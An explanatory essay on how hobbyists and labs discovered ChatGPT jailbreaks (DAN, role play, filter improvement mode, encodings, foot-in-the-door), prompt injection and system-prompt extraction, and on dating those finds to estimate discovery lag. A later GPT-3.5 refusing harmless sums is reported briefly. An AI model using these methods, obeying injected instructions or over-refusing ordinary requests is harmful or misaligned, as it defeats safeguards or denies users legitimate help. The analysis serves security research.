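# Hobbyist jailbreakers as first discoverers of language model failures, and what their unrecorded finds do to estimates of discovery lag

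## Jailbreaks, the people who look for them, and why discovery dates matter

A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people can talk to. Without further training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety training, which makes the model refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what safety training was meant to prevent.

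OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began posting jailbreaks for it on Twitter and Reddit. Some of those posts showed weaknesses that researchers defined and measured only months or years later. Others repeated what researchers already knew. Telling the two apart requires dating the finds, which often left little trace. The dates also help in judging how much difference it made to publish a weakness, because that depends on how soon other people would have found it.

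### What safety training does

Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the blog Astral Codex Ten described the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Testers ask the model awkward questions. People penalise its bad answers and reward its good ones, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make bad answers less likely. Nobody writes a list of forbidden sentences. The training generalises to some extent, so penalising a racist sentence also makes a sexist one less likely.

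Safety training generalises only so far. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, once tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and penalise some 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Astral Codex Ten guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, and so on, without ever reaching zero. Suppose that guess is right and a model starts by failing once in 1,000 conversations. Four batches of 6,000 examples would reduce that to once in 16,000, which still leaves about 60 failures in a million conversations. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that users find failures by chance, while jailbreakers look for them. Early ChatGPT, for example, refused some requests in ordinary English but answered them when the user wrote them in a computer encoding.

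Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to prevent, which people can dispute. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the reactions. Anthropic said the method was potentially a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In an earlier contest, it had counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report, thought the model had simply done defensive work as intended. Dating the discovery would require first deciding whether the method was a jailbreak.

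### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Prompt injection is often called jailbreaking, but it is a different failure. Willison coined the term, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps his distinction. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on the model by mixing untrusted text into the developer's trusted instructions. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, gives the example of an email assistant that is asked to summarise an inbox in which a stranger's message contains an order to delete the inbox. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and may follow the stranger's order. This can happen without any failure of safety training, since deleting email is a legitimate task for the assistant. The attack also harms the user, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the attacker.

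People use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people often wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a well-known list of software security risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as did a report by the US standards agency NIST that Willison criticised on this point. Sander Schulhoff, who ran a large prompt-hacking competition, describes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* how a discussion on X changed his mind about the two terms. Willison's distinction is better for dating discoveries because the two failures have different causes, and a model that refused every harmful request might still follow instructions in a stranger's email. But an old post may use either term for either failure, so the term alone doesn't show which one the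 post describes.

### The people who look

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) give the fullest account of who was looking for jailbreaks in the first weeks. They interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, for nearly 27 hours in all. They started with the most active people in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee for further names.

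A hobbyist, in the strict sense, attacks models outside a job or research post. Many of the 28 do not clearly fit this definition. Their employers included Microsoft, Google and several universities. Their job titles ranged from research scientist and penetration tester to artist, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, which companies pay to attack their own systems. Yet most attacked language models in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. The same person can therefore be both a hobbyist and a professional, so checking a claim that "hobbyists found it first" requires knowing who posted the find and in what capacity.

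These people had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking, and at least 18 other terms came up, "scrying" and "spellcasting" among them. (A search of old posts for the word "jailbreak" will miss a good deal.) Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" and defined it by five features:

- It seeks limits: the attacker wants output that the model's makers did not want.
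- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, with people writing the prompts by hand.
- It is a team effort, in the loose sense that people borrow and vary one another's prompts.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work.

The jailbreakers' motives were mostly curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one interviewee said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in the open. There were professional and social rewards too. One person hoped someone would hire him to do it, and another had a post that reached 100,000 people.

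The study can miss the first person to find a jailbreak because the researchers recruited people who posted in public and treated open sharing as part of red teaming. Someone who found a jailbreak in December 2022 and told no one would not be in the sample and would barely count as a red teamer. The same selection problem weakens the finding that the attackers meant no harm. That finding also relies on what the attackers told an interviewer, as the researchers acknowledge.

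Even among jailbreakers who shared their finds, most had no system for tracking prompts or outputs, and the community's knowledge was scattered in screenshots across several platforms. One interviewee, whose blog post had become a reference for early jailbreaks, insisted that he had only gathered the examples and that most were other people's. A publication date can also trail the events a study describes by years. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) appeared in peer-reviewed form in the journal PLOS ONE in January 2025, two years after its last interview.

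### One prompt and an attack class

Inie and colleagues used the interviews to draw up a catalogue of 35 techniques, grouped into 12 strategies and five broad categories. There are only 34 different techniques, because "stop sequences", marks that signal the end of a piece of text, appears under two strategies. The language category covers tricks with code and encodings, and rhetoric covers the kind of persuasion that works on people. "Possible worlds" covers prompts that describe a setting with other rules, while "fictionalizing" covers stories, poems and role play, including the well-known DAN prompts. The last category, stratagems, includes techniques such as asking again.

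The individual prompt, an exact string of words, is below all three levels. An attack class is a family of inputs that work for the same reason. It sits roughly at the level of the strategy or the technique, though exactly where is partly a matter of choice. In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from a single website into ten patterns.

The choice matters because prompts and classes have very different lifespans. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that an attack's wording is unlikely to carry over from one model to another, while the strategy behind it usually does. She was defending her own framework, but one of her interviewees unintentionally provided further support. After hearing that the classic wording no longer worked on an Anthropic model, this person wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. The class outlasted that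 wording, since Willison records that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer was still calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

Willison summarises an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fixed prompts succeeded between 0% and 62% of the time, depending on the defence. Automated attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and a contest with 500 human participants beat all 12. A defence can therefore stop every prompt on a list without fixing the underlying weakness. Claiming to be the first to find a class of jailbreaks is thus a larger claim than claiming to be the first to find one prompt, and it needs more evidence.

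In one example from the catalogue, an interviewee described getting a model to accept a harmless request and then asking for slightly more at each turn. Inie and colleagues point out that a 2024 paper later described this escalation as the "foot-in-the-door" technique. The interview shows that somebody knew the technique about a year before that paper, but it could have been discovered much earlier.

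### What a date is worth

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness that somebody else would have found independently a time *L* later. *L* is the discovery lag. If the researcher publishes at once, the publication brings knowledge of the weakness forward by at most *L*. If the experiments and writing take a time *w*, it brings that knowledge forward by *L* − *w*, or not at all if *w* is larger than *L*. This gain in time is the core of a publication's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

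Suppose a paper about a weakness takes six months to write. It comes out four months before the next person finds the weakness if the lag between discoveries is ten months, but five months after if the lag is one month. Short lags do happen. Inie and colleagues mention two automatic jailbreaking tools, both called AutoDAN, that came out simultaneously, though the shared name does not prove that they used the same method.

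The lag also affects whom a finder should tell. Suppose someone finds a weakness on 1 January, and the developer needs two months to repair it after learning of it. Suppose also that the next finder is an attacker who posts the find at once, so the developer learns of it the same day. The table shows the exposure, which is the time during which attackers know of the weakness and the developer has not yet repaired it.

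| What the finder does on 1 January | Lag of one month (next find 1 February) | Lag of ten months (next find 1 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes | 2 months | 2 months |
| Tells only the developer | 1 month | None |
| Keeps silent | 2 months | 2 months |

A private report removes all of the exposure if the lag is ten months, but only half if the lag is one month. Publishing the find and telling no one lead to equally long exposure, but publishing makes it start earlier by the length of the lag. The argument for keeping a find quiet while the developer repairs it is therefore strong when lags are long and weaker as they shrink.

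The bound of *L* concerns only the first other person to know of a method. That person might have told nobody, whereas a paper can give the method to thousands of people on the day it appears. The bound also leaves out what formal work adds beyond the date. A measured attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives a response it should have refused, may persuade a developer to act when a screenshot had not. The example also assumes that a repair works, which is optimistic for jailbreaks.

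The most awkward problem is estimating the lag, *L*, when some discoveries go unrecorded. If two papers describe the same weakness ten months apart, the lag looks like ten months. But a hobbyist may have found the weakness between the two papers and left no record, in which case the true lag is shorter. If a hobbyist found it before either paper, the supposed discoverer was a rediscoverer, and some of the attackers he worried about tipping off may already have known.

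### The next attacker and the developer

The table used the same date for when the next attacker would have known about the failure and when the developer would have known, on the assumption that the attacker posts the find. In practice, the two dates can be far apart.

Developers can see activity that attackers cannot. Willison said in October 2025 that OpenAI can monitor its entire user base for new attack patterns, so a successful new attack should work only briefly. This is a judgement about what the company could do, and a developer learns nothing from a logged conversation that nobody has examined. Developers also look for weaknesses themselves. According to an account that Willison quotes, by March 2023 OpenAI was using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. It could therefore have known of a failure that no outsider had yet found.

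Developers also learn from the public. One guess, published on Astral Codex Ten, was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to use the public as free labour for finding bad prompts. Inie and colleagues report that developers did use hobbyists' public collections, and their interviewees watched attacks stop working from one week to the next. Attackers and the developer can learn of a weakness on the same day if a hobbyist posts the jailbreak openly, but if a small group keeps it to itself, attackers know of it first, perhaps long before the developer does.

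The difference can reverse the advice. If the developer in the example had found the weakness on its own on 1 December, the repair would be ready on 1 February. Silence would then cause no exposure in either column, since no attacker would have known of the weakness before the repair, and a private report would give the developer no new information. Publishing on 1 January would create a month of avoidable exposure.

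## Deciding what counts as the same failure: role play and DAN

To measure a discovery lag, someone must first decide which finds count as the same, and that decision can change who came first.

In December 2022 a college student posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who did not have to obey the rules. He was probably the first person to post that wording. But other Reddit users had already made ChatGPT play characters, and Anthropic staff had described role play as a way of attacking a language model before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2023, researchers at Berkeley offered an explanation of why prompts like DAN worked. There are several reasonable answers to who found the failure first, depending on whether "the failure" means the DAN wording, role play in general, or the reason such prompts work.

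### Four possible units

A claim to have found a failure first can be about a prompt, a technique, an attack class or an underlying cause. For DAN, the prompt is the student's exact text. The technique is telling the model that it is in a mode, or playing a character, that the rules don't apply to. The attack class is role play in general. The underlying cause is whatever it is about safety training that lets role play work.

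These units nest, since anyone who finds the DAN prompt has also found an instance of role play, so the first find of a class can't be later than the first find of any prompt in it. A wider unit includes more finds, which usually shortens the lag by bringing the second find closer to the first. Hardly anyone will write the DAN prompt word for word without having read it, so its lag is practically endless, whereas many people made ChatGPT play a part within days of its release. But a wider unit can also lengthen the lag by including one isolated early find, as it does by two to three months with Anthropic's.

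Researchers also draw the boundaries between classes in different places. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) puts role play and mock research experiments together under "pretending", while *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) has separate labels for fictional worlds and impersonation. Willison's blog post *A new AI game* (4 December 2022) gave readers two tips for getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes: ask what evil characters in a novel might do, or talk about an "opposites world". Both would probably count as pretending in Liu's scheme, and so as one find, but they would fall into separate categories in Inie's catalogue and count as two.

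### A test for sameness

Two finds count as the same failure if they work for the same reason, they get the same kind of forbidden output, and the earlier finder described theirs well enough for others to reuse it. The earlier finder need not have known why it worked, since someone judging the claim can figure that out afterwards.

The best evidence about why a jailbreak works comes from changing one part of the prompt and leaving the rest alone. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) did this with a prompt that told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The prompt got forbidden answers to about seven of 32 harmful requests, and to two when a plain greeting replaced the phrase. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the phrase accounted for much of the prompt's success.

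The condition on output rules out the first DAN exchange. The student asked for the date and time, ChatGPT answered that it could not know, and DAN named a date. This shows that the model would drop a disclaimer, not that it would help with a crime. DAN's comments about Hitler in the same student's post are better evidence, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid that subject. But a prompt that produces offensive opinions may not work well on other requests. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tried invented characters on three models and 43 kinds of forbidden content. They counted 96% of answers as harmful when the request was to promote xenophobia, against 46% of answers overall.

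A screenshot that shows only the model's answer doesn't meet the reuse condition, but a full prompt does, and so does a general description with an example.

Finds that pass the test can still differ in how much the finder knew. It helps to sort them into four grades:

- An accident is a forbidden answer that the finder can't repeat or explain.
- A reusable trick works again, including for other people.
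- A recognised class exists once someone has noticed that several tricks work in the same way and has described what they share.
- A measured effect is an attack success rate for a stated model and set of requests, preferably with a comparison against plain requests.

It is easy to mistake a chance success for a working jailbreak. When Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 with no jailbreak, it answered one. If early ChatGPT was similar, and 1,000 people each tried a useless trick once, about 31 would have seen it succeed. Those 31 would also be the most likely to post a screenshot. One forum user remarked that pressing the "try again" button was often enough to get an answer.

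The grades matter because a hobbyist's trick and a researcher's measurement are different achievements. Part of the delay between them is the time needed to measure.

### The first week of December 2022

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gathered the methods people had found by the end of ChatGPT's first day. Users had told ChatGPT that it was in "filter improvement mode", put forbidden requests inside stories and poems, and had it play a role. They had also posed as investigators, asked for cutesy internet slang, requested examples of how a model should not behave, and politely insisted. The post also records that ChatGPT refused a user who claimed to need the information to make a novel accurate.

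A second round-up on the same forum, from 5 December, is more useful because its author tested the methods, mostly by asking ChatGPT how to hot-wire a car. ChatGPT refused when the author asked plainly.

| Method | Result on 5 December 2022 |
|---|---|
| Switching ChatGPT to an unsafe mode | A short version had worked on 4 December but now failed; the longer "filter improvement mode" worked |
| Asking for a poem, rap, hint, code, dialogue or slang | Worked, but inconsistently |
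| Reminding ChatGPT of what it had agreed to do | Worked |
| Getting ChatGPT to reveal its hidden instructions | Usually worked; failed once in six attempts |
| Telling ChatGPT that it could browse the web | Changed its answers, though it had no real access |
| Having ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal | Worked, without directly bypassing the safeguards |
| Telling ChatGPT to ignore its content filter | Not reproduced; succeeded only with the help of reminders |
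| Stating something false so that ChatGPT would correct it | No apparent effect |

The last row shows a find that was explained wrongly. Somebody had concluded that ChatGPT gave away forbidden information to correct a user's mistake. The author tried three versions of the conversation and found that asking directly, with the right technical term, worked just as well.

This second author also saw that the poems, raps, code and dialogue all put a layer of abstraction between the user and the forbidden request. That counts as recognising a class, and it came less than a week after ChatGPT's release. The class is wider than role play, though, because a poem doesn't need a character.

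### DAN on Reddit

The student who wrote DAN posted as walkerspider. He was 22 and gave only his first name, Walker, to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Other users then revised his prompt:

| Date | Event | Reddit user or author |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2022 | First DAN exchange | walkerspider |
| 15 December 2022 | Guide to making a DAN | Seabout |
| 16 December 2022 | DAN 2.0 | AfSchool |
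| 9 January 2023 | DAN 3.0 | David Blunk |
| 4 February 2023 | DAN 5.0 | SessionGloomy |

The dates from 15 December onwards come from Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, which credits Seabout with the first guide and does not mention walkerspider. However, Seabout's guide, as printed there, opens with nearly the same words that The Washington Post attributes to Walker, so either Seabout or Walker must have copied the other.

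The date of the first exchange suggests that Walker came first. Kotaku's *Oh No ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) reproduces the exchange, in which DAN gives the date as 14 December 2022, a day before Seabout's guide. Kotaku calls this date wrong because ChatGPT knew nothing after 2021. But DAN could have got the date from ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which contained the current date when the second round-up's author got ChatGPT to reveal them on 5 December. The time of day that DAN also gave was probably made up. A chatbot's statement is poor evidence for a date, but this one fits the rest of the record.

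Walker has a good claim to the DAN prompt, but by his own account other people were using the technique behind it before him. He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he got the idea while scrolling through a Reddit forum full of "evil" versions of ChatGPT. He had also learned there how to make ChatGPT talk like a teenage "mean girl". He wanted a neutral version, and spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt.

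Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI of blocking it, which is plausible because the company's chief technology officer said in December that it was updating the model weekly. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and a prompt that works only some of the time will sometimes seem to break even if OpenAI hasn't changed anything. Know Your Meme dates a crackdown to around the time of DAN 3.0, in early January.

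DAN 5.0 added a points game in which the character would "die" if it kept slipping back into being ChatGPT. It belongs to the same class as the first DAN, but the threat may be a separate technique. Someone would have to run the same prompt with and without the threat to find out.

DAN 5.0 also drew press coverage. Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) relayed a CNBC report on 8 February. Anyone who dated DAN from the news would place it too late, since the first DAN exchange took place 56 days earlier.

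### What the first papers measured

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, the earliest from 11 February 2023, two months after the first DAN. Three of the researchers sorted them separately, starting with eight categories from a Learn Prompting guide, and then met to settle their differences. They found that 76 of the prompts (about 97%) involved pretending. This figure measures how popular the class was on one website that spring, but not its share of all finds, because people put their best-known prompts on such sites.

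Liu and colleagues' measurement was new. They tried each prompt five times with each of 40 forbidden questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 attempts, and found that GPT-4 resisted better. In terms of the four grades, they supplied the measured effect, after hobbyists had supplied the tricks and part of the classification.

In November 2023 Shah and colleagues automated the search for characters, using GPT-4 to invent personas likely to go along with a given request and to write the prompts. The share of GPT-4's answers that were harmful rose from 0.23% without a persona to 42% with one. The true rate was probably higher, since the program that judged the answers missed about a third of the harmful ones. The team estimated that a person needs one to four hours to write a successful persona attack by hand, which fits Walker's hour and a half.

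Shah and colleagues should not get credit for discovering persona attacks in November 2023, and they don't claim it. They cite several earlier papers on personas. They added the automation and the range of topics.

### Wei's two causes

Wei and colleagues asked why jailbreaks work at all, and proposed two causes.

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an implausible continuation. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives" and use it to explain DAN. The DAN prompt contains many instructions about how to play the character, which engage the model's training to follow instructions. It also makes the model begin its answer with the character's name, after which a refusal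 is an unlikely continuation.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. The clearest example is that early ChatGPT sometimes answered requests written in a computer encoding.

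Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building new attacks from them and comparing these with prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Their encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoding. The most successful prompt from the website, which used role play, worked more often on the weaker model, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of the time on GPT-4. Combining several simple attacks raised the success rate on GPT-4 to 94%.

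These results support the idea that different jailbreaks can have different causes, but they don't place every jailbreak under just one of the two. Anthropic had apparently trained its model Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and role play almost entirely failed on it. (Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack had a success rate of zero, though their table gives 9% for one of the website's prompts.) If training on role play stops role-play attacks, a lack of such training was presumably part of why they had worked, which sounds more like mismatched generalisation. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside the role play, so it may have learned to refuse the format itself. It is unclear whether the fix lasted, because Shah and colleagues later got harmful answers from Claude v1.3's successor, Claude 2, 61% of the time, though with different prompts and requests.

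Researchers still treat the two causes as a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the models' internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still tested mismatched generalisation with combinations of attacks.

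Cause is too broad a unit for deciding who found a failure first, since two causes are supposed to cover nearly every jailbreak, and the sorting may change with the next paper. A single prompt is too narrow, because its success can depend on the details of a test. Fortune reported in April 2023 that a persona prompt, "evil confidant", worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues got no forbidden answers when they entered this prompt as an ordinary message, but it worked 53% of the time when they put it where a developer's instructions normally go. For most claims, a class of jailbreaks is the most useful unit, provided that whoever makes the claim says where the class's boundaries are.

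### What laboratories knew before ChatGPT

The best evidence against the claim that hobbyists were first is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which came out in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its models, and Ganguli and colleagues published the resulting 38,961 attempts.

In discussing the limits of that data, Ganguli and colleagues write that Anthropic staff had informally found successful kinds of attack that were missing from it, including one they call "roleplay attacks". The staff asked a model with safety training to play a malevolent character. In one example, they asked it to enter a mode named after the message board 4chan, and it produced offensive text.

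The role-play attack counts as the same failure as DAN because it gets forbidden output by giving the model a part to play, and a reader could reuse the idea from the description. It also resembles the mode switching of ChatGPT's first week. It is a recognised, named class of attack, though Ganguli and colleagues did not report how often it worked.

Its absence from the crowdworkers' data is less certain than it looks. Reviewers labelled only about 1,000 of the attempts, and by the kind of harm, such as hate speech or violence, rather than the method. Nobody seems to have counted methods across the whole set. Most of the crowdworkers also earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which gave them a reason not to experiment much. Some filled in the same template repeatedly.

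Within days of the release, LessWrong users were arguing about whether OpenAI had known about role play. One view was that the public had caught the company by surprise. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the attacks were easy to find and that OpenAI had admitted at launch that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". Another commenter, citing Anthropic's paper, argued that hundreds of paid testers had done much less damage to Anthropic's best model than the internet did to ChatGPT in a day. Someone replied that Anthropic's own staff had found role play anyway, without much effort.

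The commenters who thought that OpenAI knew were probably right, because a company training a chatbot to refuse would likely have tried something so simple. But this is an inference, while Anthropic's knowledge is on record. OpenAI's launch statement fails the test because it names no method that anyone could reuse. One participant suggested that, before releasing a model, a developer could publish hashes of the attacks it already knows, to avoid such arguments. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. If OpenAI had done this, it could have proved what it knew without teaching anyone a jailbreak.

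Hobbyists wrote DAN and were the first to show in public that role play worked on ChatGPT, but going by the surviving records, they did not discover role play as a class of failure.

### Reading a later idea into an early post

After Wei and colleagues named two causes of jailbreaks, it became easy to see them in older texts. Ten months earlier, Ganguli and colleagues had written that role-play attacks exploit the model's helpfulness, and elsewhere in the paper they mentioned a fundamental tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. This only partly anticipates competing objectives, one of the two causes. Ganguli and colleagues raised the tension as a problem for training, because a model can be perfectly harmless by refusing everything. They did not use it to explain jailbreaks in general or to predict new ones.

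A discussion under the release-day post comes closer to mismatched generalisation. One commenter suggested that training a model against the usual way of asking for something might not affect what it does when someone asks for a poem about it. Another suspected that developers had far more data for teaching a model to write than for teaching it what to hold back. Together these comments contain most of Wei's account, without the experiments. They deserve some credit, if they really date from December 2022. (Comment threads can stay open for years, so the date of a post does not settle the date of a comment under it.)

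One safeguard is to ask what a reader at the time could have predicted from the early text alone. Willison wrote on 4 December that jailbreaking was easy for anyone who applied some imagination. He was right, but his remark gives no reason to expect one method to work better than another. The comment about poems implies that other unusual forms should work too, and the encoded requests support this. If a reader could make the prediction only by knowing the later theory, the early post should not get credit for that theory.

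### The lag for each unit

The table gives the lag for each choice of unit. If a paper is dated only by month, the range covers every day in that month.

| Unit | Earlier record | Later record | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: the first DAN text | Reddit, 14 December 2022 | Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | 138 to 168 |
| Technique: switching to a mode without rules | Ganguli and colleagues, September 2022 | LessWrong, 4 December 2022 | 65 to 94 |
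| Class: role play, from public use on ChatGPT to measurement | LessWrong, 4 December 2022 | Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | 148 to 178 |
| Class: role play, from first naming to measurement | Ganguli and colleagues, September 2022 | Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | 213 to 272 |
| Class: role play, from public use to automated personas | LessWrong, 4 December 2022 | Shah and colleagues, November 2023 | 332 to 361 |
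| Cause: from DAN to competing objectives | Reddit, 14 December 2022 | Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | 199 to 229 |

A writer could favor the hobbyists by citing only the fifth row, which puts them almost a year ahead, or the laboratories by citing only the second, in which Anthropic leads by two to three months.

The second row is also the only one that could be a discovery lag in the strict sense, provided the people who switched ChatGPT's mode did not get the idea from Anthropic's paper. Counting a similar trick listed in the release-day post would shorten the range by a few days.

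The rows that end with Liu and colleagues measure how long researchers took to formalise something that other people already knew. The fifth row overstates that time, because Liu and colleagues had measured role play six months before Shah and colleagues did. In the last row, Walker had used whatever makes role play work but hadn't proposed an explanation, so the 199 to 229 days separate two different discoveries. Wei and colleagues cite earlier papers on attacking GPT-3.5. If one of those measured role play, the lags in the rows that end in May 2023 are too long as well.

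## Finding and dating the earliest community record

An estimate of the lag between two finds is only as reliable as the search for the earlier date. Let *F* be the day somebody first found a failure, *R* the day somebody first recorded it, and *A* the date of the earliest record an investigator finds. Then *F* ≤ *R* ≤ *A*. More searching can move *A* back towards *R*, but it won't show how far *F* lies before *R*. That gap is a few hours if a hobbyist posts a trick on the evening he finds it, but it can be months if a small group keeps the trick to itself.

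Security researchers have dated threats in a similar way before. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (2014) lists the year in which several kinds of attack first appeared in a report, a professional article, a scientific paper and a patent application. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the first report dates from 1999 and the first scientific paper from 2000. In most cases the scientific paper came about a year after the first report. But because the dates are whole years, a one-year gap could mean anything from one day to almost two years. Some of the early dates are also second-hand. The 2006 date for advanced persistent threats (long, patient break-ins by skilled attackers) comes from a 2011 document.

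### The search, step by step

A sensible search starts with the paper that formalised the failure and moves on to records that are harder to reach. The early steps provide usernames and wording to use as search terms in the later ones, which helps because jailbreakers had no shared vocabulary.

1. Find the paper's first version, and check that it already contains the claim. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, first posted their study of online jailbreaks in August 2023. The later text analyses prompts up to December 2023 and cites papers from 2024, so some of its results cannot date from August.
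2. Follow the paper's citations to the pages themselves. Shen and colleagues cite the LessWrong round-up from ChatGPT's release day, which takes a reader straight back to the first jailbreaks.
3. Look for other dated round-ups. A round-up gives a latest possible date for every method on it, and its links may lead to the original posts.
4. Search the Reddit archives. Pushshift was a large collection of copied Reddit posts, and *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes Arctic Shift as its maintained successor. Arctic Shift also supplies monthly post counts for each community, which can reveal a hole in the archive. The search should cover replies as well as posts, and start from the day the community opened.
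5. Ask for Discord exports. Discord is a messaging platform divided into servers, which people join through an invitation. An outsider can't search a server, so this step needs a member who will save the messages to a file. A member could alter such a file, so a second member's copy is a useful check.
6. Search the web archives. The Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, keeps dated copies of web pages. A similar service is archive.today, from which *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) recovered old subscriber counts for Reddit's main ChatGPT community.

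Reading through the posting histories of well-known jailbreakers will often miss the first person to find a trick, who may never have posted before or since. In the data behind *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, 89,346 people posted in the community, half or more of them only once, and just 32 posted more than 50 times. Newcomers wrote around half of each day's posts.

Researchers also know of a failure before they publish it, so comparing a paper's date with a hobbyist's post from the day of discovery favours the hobbyist. Researchers sometimes leave earlier dated records, such as emails, that can show what they knew before publication. Shen and colleagues, for example, reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, one of which had acknowledged the report by the time the team submitted the paper.

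### Grading what the search turns up

Records differ in what they prove. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A post with the full prompt, the platform's timestamp and a copy that an archive made soon afterwards | Somebody had written this text by that day | The prompt may not have worked |
| The same post without an archived copy | Somebody posted on that day | The user may have edited the text since |
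| A dated snapshot of a web page | The text existed by the date of the snapshot | The text may be much older |
| A dated round-up or news report | People knew of the method by that date | The writer may have described it wrongly |
| A screenshot that nobody can trace to a post | Somebody probably saw this output at some point | Screenshots are easy to crop or fake |
| A recollection | Somebody believes that they knew of it by then | Memories shift, and people like to have been first |

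On this scale, the evidence for the date of the first DAN exchange is weaker than a timestamp on the original post, and the only evidence for the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that supposedly inspired it is a recollection. That recollection could still be a good lead because it includes a place and a rough date, so somebody could search a Reddit archive from the first two weeks of December for those versions.

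Even a reliable timestamp does not show that a prompt worked, and testing the prompt today may not either. Shen and colleagues ran 55 popular prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded on average 69% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. The November version refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when the team asked them using the failed prompts. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Someone who first tried the prompts on the November version might have decided that most of them had never worked. Replies from the time are better evidence, because people who tried a prompt often wrote whether it had worked for them.

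### The largest archive of early jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, dated from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks.

| Source | Jailbreak prompts | Dates of the prompts collected |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit: r/ChatGPT | 176 | February to November 2023 |
| Reddit: r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | 24 | December 2022 to November 2023 |
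| Reddit: r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 225 | February to November 2023 |
| Discord: ChatGPT | 214 | February to December 2023 |
| Discord: ChatGPT Prompt Engineering | 67 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Discord: Spreadsheet Warriors | 61 | December 2022 to September 2023 |
| Discord: AI Prompt Sharing | 17 | March to April 2023 |
| Discord: LLM Promptwriting | 78 | March to December 2023 |
| Discord: BreakGPT | 32 | April to September 2023 |
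| Website: AIPRM | 25 | January to June 2023 |
| Website: FlowGPT | 405 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Website: Jailbreak Chat | 79 | February to May 2023 |
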